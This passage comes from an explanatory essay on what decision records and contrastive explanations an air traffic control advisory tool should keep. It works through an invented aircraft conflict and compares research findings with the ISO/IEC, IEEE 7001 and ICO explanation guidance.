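Slowing A by 40 knots passed the filter but scored badly. A was going to reach the crossing point first, and slowing it would give B time to catch up. A would arrive after 5.45 minutes and B after 5.5, and they would come within a quarter of a mile of each other. A different tool might have treated the 5-mile minimum as a hard rule and removed this option earlier, so the record has to show the stage at which this tool dropped it.

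The tool did not evaluate any turns. If B had turned ten degrees to the right at 10:15:00 to pass behind A, the closest approach would have been 8.0 miles, by the same geometry and assuming no other traffic was in the way. Airliners also turn faster than they slow down. A log of the tool's calculations therefore could not include the best answer to this conflict.

Kent and colleagues limited Bluebird's agent Mallard to a library of manoeuvre types to keep its reasoning readable and close to controllers' practice. Mallard also stops at the first plan it finds safe, even if a later one would give a shorter route. A record of its advice should mark the remaining strategies as untried, because saying they scored worse would be false.

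An auditor can compare the tool's design documents with what controllers would normally do to find missing manoeuvre types. SKYbrary recommends speed control mainly for aircraft following one another, and usually prefers another method, such as a level change, for converging aircraft in a complex situation. A controller reading this record would probably first ask why the tool recommended a speed change rather than another manoeuvre.

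### Why B and not A

That question is contrastive, meaning it asks why one thing happened instead of another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Hilton's observation that every "why" question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". "Why slow B?" could mean "rather than A", "rather than turning it" or "rather than doing nothing", and each has a different answer.

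*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives a formal account of such answers, which present the difference between part of what explains the actual result and the matching part for the alternative. The answer to "why B and not A" leaves out most of the record, because the wind, the level and the 5-mile minimum are the same in both cases. The difference is that A is four miles nearer the crossing point and will arrive first, so slowing B widens the gap, while slowing A would close it.

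People often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactuals, but a counterfactual changes the inputs, while a contrastive explanation keeps them and compares two options.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter answers become when they explain why an agent did one thing rather than another. These agents choose among plans based on their goals and beliefs. In a coffee-fetching example, the full explanation of why the agent took its own staff card had six parts, while the explanation of why it took its own card rather than a colleague's had two. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, full explanations grew with the complexity of the choice, but once they exceeded about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

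Winikoff's method also separates options whose conditions failed, like the blocked descent, from options the agent valued less, like the slower A. But it can only explain alternatives that are in the agent's plans, so the agent could not answer "why not turn?" *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents contrastive explanations for a ship's collision-avoidance software and has a similar limit, because it assumes that the alternative is among the routes the software has already evaluated.

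Their display compares the proposed route with the original and one alternative. To keep the text short, it gives only the aim on which the proposed route has the largest advantage over the alternative, such as distance from another ship. This suits a busy officer but is one-sided, because the calculation leaves out every aim on which the alternative was better. An auditor needs those too, so in the invented conflict the explanation must also state that the speed change delays B by 30 seconds and depends on a prompt response.

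The evidence that contrastive answers help supervisors is limited. Jose and colleagues tested such answers with four experienced officers, who found them useful, especially when several ships were nearby, but also reported a higher workload. In one of the four test situations, three officers rejected the software's proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a different manoeuvre. The explanation could not cover that option because the software had no way to negotiate.

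*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment from outside transport, in which 628 people chose exercises for others with or without an AI's help. Explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made improved people's own skill more than ordinary explanations did, with no loss of accuracy. They also seemed to work better than comparisons with a randomly chosen alternative, though that difference was only marginally significant. This is some evidence that it matters which alternative a tool compares its advice with.

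### Which alternatives to keep

No record can list every alternative. Headings in five-degree steps give 72 choices, and Kent and colleagues count 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair, even with speed and timing fixed. Most of these are absurd, such as turning both aircraft around.

*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports experiments in which people worked out which alternative a questioner had in mind from what stood out once the result was known, rather than by searching through a list of alternatives. Earlier research it cites suggests that people favour alternatives that follow the usual norms. The language models tested did not match people's choices, so a developer should not rely on a language model to guess which alternative a controller has in mind.

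A workable rule would save these alternatives for every recommendation:

1. No change, so that a reader can see what the advice was meant to prevent.
2. The same manoeuvre given to the other aircraft.
3. The best option of each manoeuvre type for each aircraft, with its score or the rule that removed it.
4. Any option that the person supervising asked about or chose instead.
5. Any option that would have won if one stated assumption had been wrong by a realistic amount.
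6. The manoeuvre types that the tool cannot generate or did not try.

The third item adapts the maritime method, which picks the best-scoring route of a given type, such as a turn to port. Three of the four officers wanted to select the alternative themselves, which is a reason to include the fourth item. The fifth item needs the most computing because the tool has to repeat its scoring with changed assumptions, but it can do this after giving the advice. The tool needs to record only once per software version which types of route it cannot generate.

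With four manoeuvre types and two aircraft, the rule would save about a dozen options, even if the tool had tried thousands. A tool that scores only eight options should save all of them. Controllers should help draw up the list of manoeuvre types, because if "slow down" and "speed up" were counted as one type, a record might contain only the better of the two.

### Two lines for the controller

The controller needs a much shorter version with the same content:

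The recommendation is to slow aircraft B by 40 knots so that it passes 5.4 NM behind aircraft A, where the minimum separation is 5 NM. Without a change, the separation would be 2.8 NM. The recommendation depends on B slowing at once. Aircraft C blocks a descent, and the system did not check turns.

Every phrase comes from a field in the record. The first line gives the action, the expected outcome and the comparison with doing nothing. The second gives the weakest assumption, the alternative a controller is most likely to think of, and the gap in the search. A controller who knows that aircraft take minutes to slow down could reject the advice from the second line alone, without working out the geometry.

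The message leaves out the software version, the age of the wind forecast and the 93 percent confidence figure. If the forecast had been ten hours old, the message should have included its age. The software should choose the weakest assumption for each recommendation by recalculating the separation, as in the table of assumptions, because people would soon stop noticing a fixed warning that appeared every time.

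Winikoff's second experiment supports keeping the message short. It used descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and the analysis covered 104 people. People who received short, contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. But people sometimes preferred the full version, perhaps because the short one compared the action with something they had not considered. The systems were all trustworthy, so the experiment does not show whether short explanations help people catch a bad recommendation.

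### Comparison with general standards

Three documents written for AI or autonomous systems in general cover parts of this record. None is an aviation rule.

The first is the technical specification TS 6254, which the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It describes methods, offers guidance, and distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected a decision, from a justification, which would be enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. The specification accepts either as an explanation, although a justification may be unfaithful to how the system decided, so an auditor should ask which one a supplier is offering. ISO/IEC also define an "outcome" as an option the system considers, which again leaves out the turn that the tool never generated.

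The second is IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an engineering association that covers the transparency of autonomous systems. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that safety-critical systems fall within its scope. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the version published in 2021 has five levels for each group of people, including users and investigators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarise the levels in the draft as they apply to robots. For investigators, they build up like this:

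- Level 1: a recording of the surroundings before and during an accident
- Level 2: a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions
- Level 3: the system's main decisions as well, in a standard format
- Level 4: the reasons for those decisions
- Level 5: tools to help investigators visualise the log

These requirements apply only to a developer who claims that level. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues warn that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. An airline that wants the reasons behind each recommendation should therefore ask specifically for level 4 for investigators.

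The third document, *What goes into an explanation?*, is guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It is mainly about decisions that affect individuals, such as a refused application, but it also names auditors as an audience. It lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It also separates explanations of how an organisation built and governed a system from explanations of one result. A conflict record belongs to the second group.

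In the table below, "inferred" means the need comes from the aviation cases, not from these documents. The required items follow the summary of the IEEE draft.

| Field | Required for a claimed IEEE level | Only suggested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and authority | – | Who is responsible (ICO) | Who could stop this clearance, and until when |
| Time and version | Date and time (level 2) | – | Version and fingerprints |
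| Inputs | Sensor inputs (level 2) | Data used and their sources (ICO) | Age, and changes before use |
| Assumptions | – | Design assumptions (ISO/IEC) | Assumptions behind this recommendation |
| ODD status and confidence | – | Uncertainty (ICO); ODD monitoring (EASA) | What the confidence figure covers |
| Constraints and trade-offs | Reasons for main decisions (level 4) | Rationale (ISO/IEC, ICO) | Points against the chosen option |
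| Excluded options | – | Contrastive methods (ISO/IEC) | Where the tool dropped each one, and what it never generated |
| Expected outcome | – | Likely effects on people (ICO) | A figure that radar can confirm or refute |
| What the supervisor saw and did | User commands (level 2) | Voice and screen recording (EASA) | Exact text, and whether it was visible |

Most of the information that exposed the bad advice in this example is in the inferred column. A level 4 log could truthfully record "only option above 5 miles" as the reason for slowing B without showing that the tool assumed an instant response or never tried a turn.

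In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi, an academic at the University of Hong Kong, proposes a framework in which aviation AI would record the information it received, the alternatives it considered and why it selected one. That record would cover the blocked descent and the slower A, but not necessarily the missing turn.

### Cost, storage and false completeness

Storage is the easiest objection to answer. Suppose the text and numbers of one record take up 20 kilobytes, and a control centre's tool makes 10,000 recommendations a day. The records would take up 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Adding a half-megabyte screen image to each record would raise the total to about 1.9 terabytes a year, which is still manageable. The centre can store the model, settings and design documents once per version and refer to them by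 fingerprint.

The larger cost is engineering. Developers have to build the recorder, show that it cannot slow the tool down or crash it, and keep old versions working. For a tool already in service, this could mean reopening an approved design. The expense is hard to justify for a tool that suggests slightly cheaper cruising levels, but easier for one whose clearances go out unless a controller objects. Where the full expense isn't justified, a tool could keep a shorter record, but it should still include the inputs, the version, the assumptions and the expected outcome, because an investigator can rebuild much of the rest from these by replay.

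Reviewers' time also costs money, and nobody can read 10,000 records a day. Software can compare each expected outcome with the radar recording and pick out the mismatches. A check that flags differences of more than half a mile would have caught this case, where the tool predicted 5.4 miles of separation and the aircraft passed 4.8 miles apart. The check would miss bad advice that a controller stopped, so vetoed and changed recommendations need a separate review.

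The most serious objection is that a form with every field filled in looks thorough, so a reader may stop asking what it leaves out. Winfield and colleagues describe a related debate among the drafters of the IEEE standard. Some worried that adding an explanation to a plain log would introduce the system's interpretation, which could be biased or wrong.

The layout should clearly separate measurements, such as B's radar position, from interpretations, such as the assumption that B reaches 440 knots at once. Developers should also allow "unknown" as an entry and never fill a gap with a default value. If an airline had not sent B's weight, a standard weight for that type of aircraft would look like data in the record but would be a guess.

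These measures don't help with factors nobody anticipated. The UK flight-planning software failed on two waypoints with the same code, and a form designed beforehand might well have had no field for that. Controllers and investigators should therefore test the form on past incidents before a tool enters service, and add a field for any cause the form doesn't cover. The raw inputs should also stay in the archive, including data the tool received but did not use, because the missing factor may be among them.
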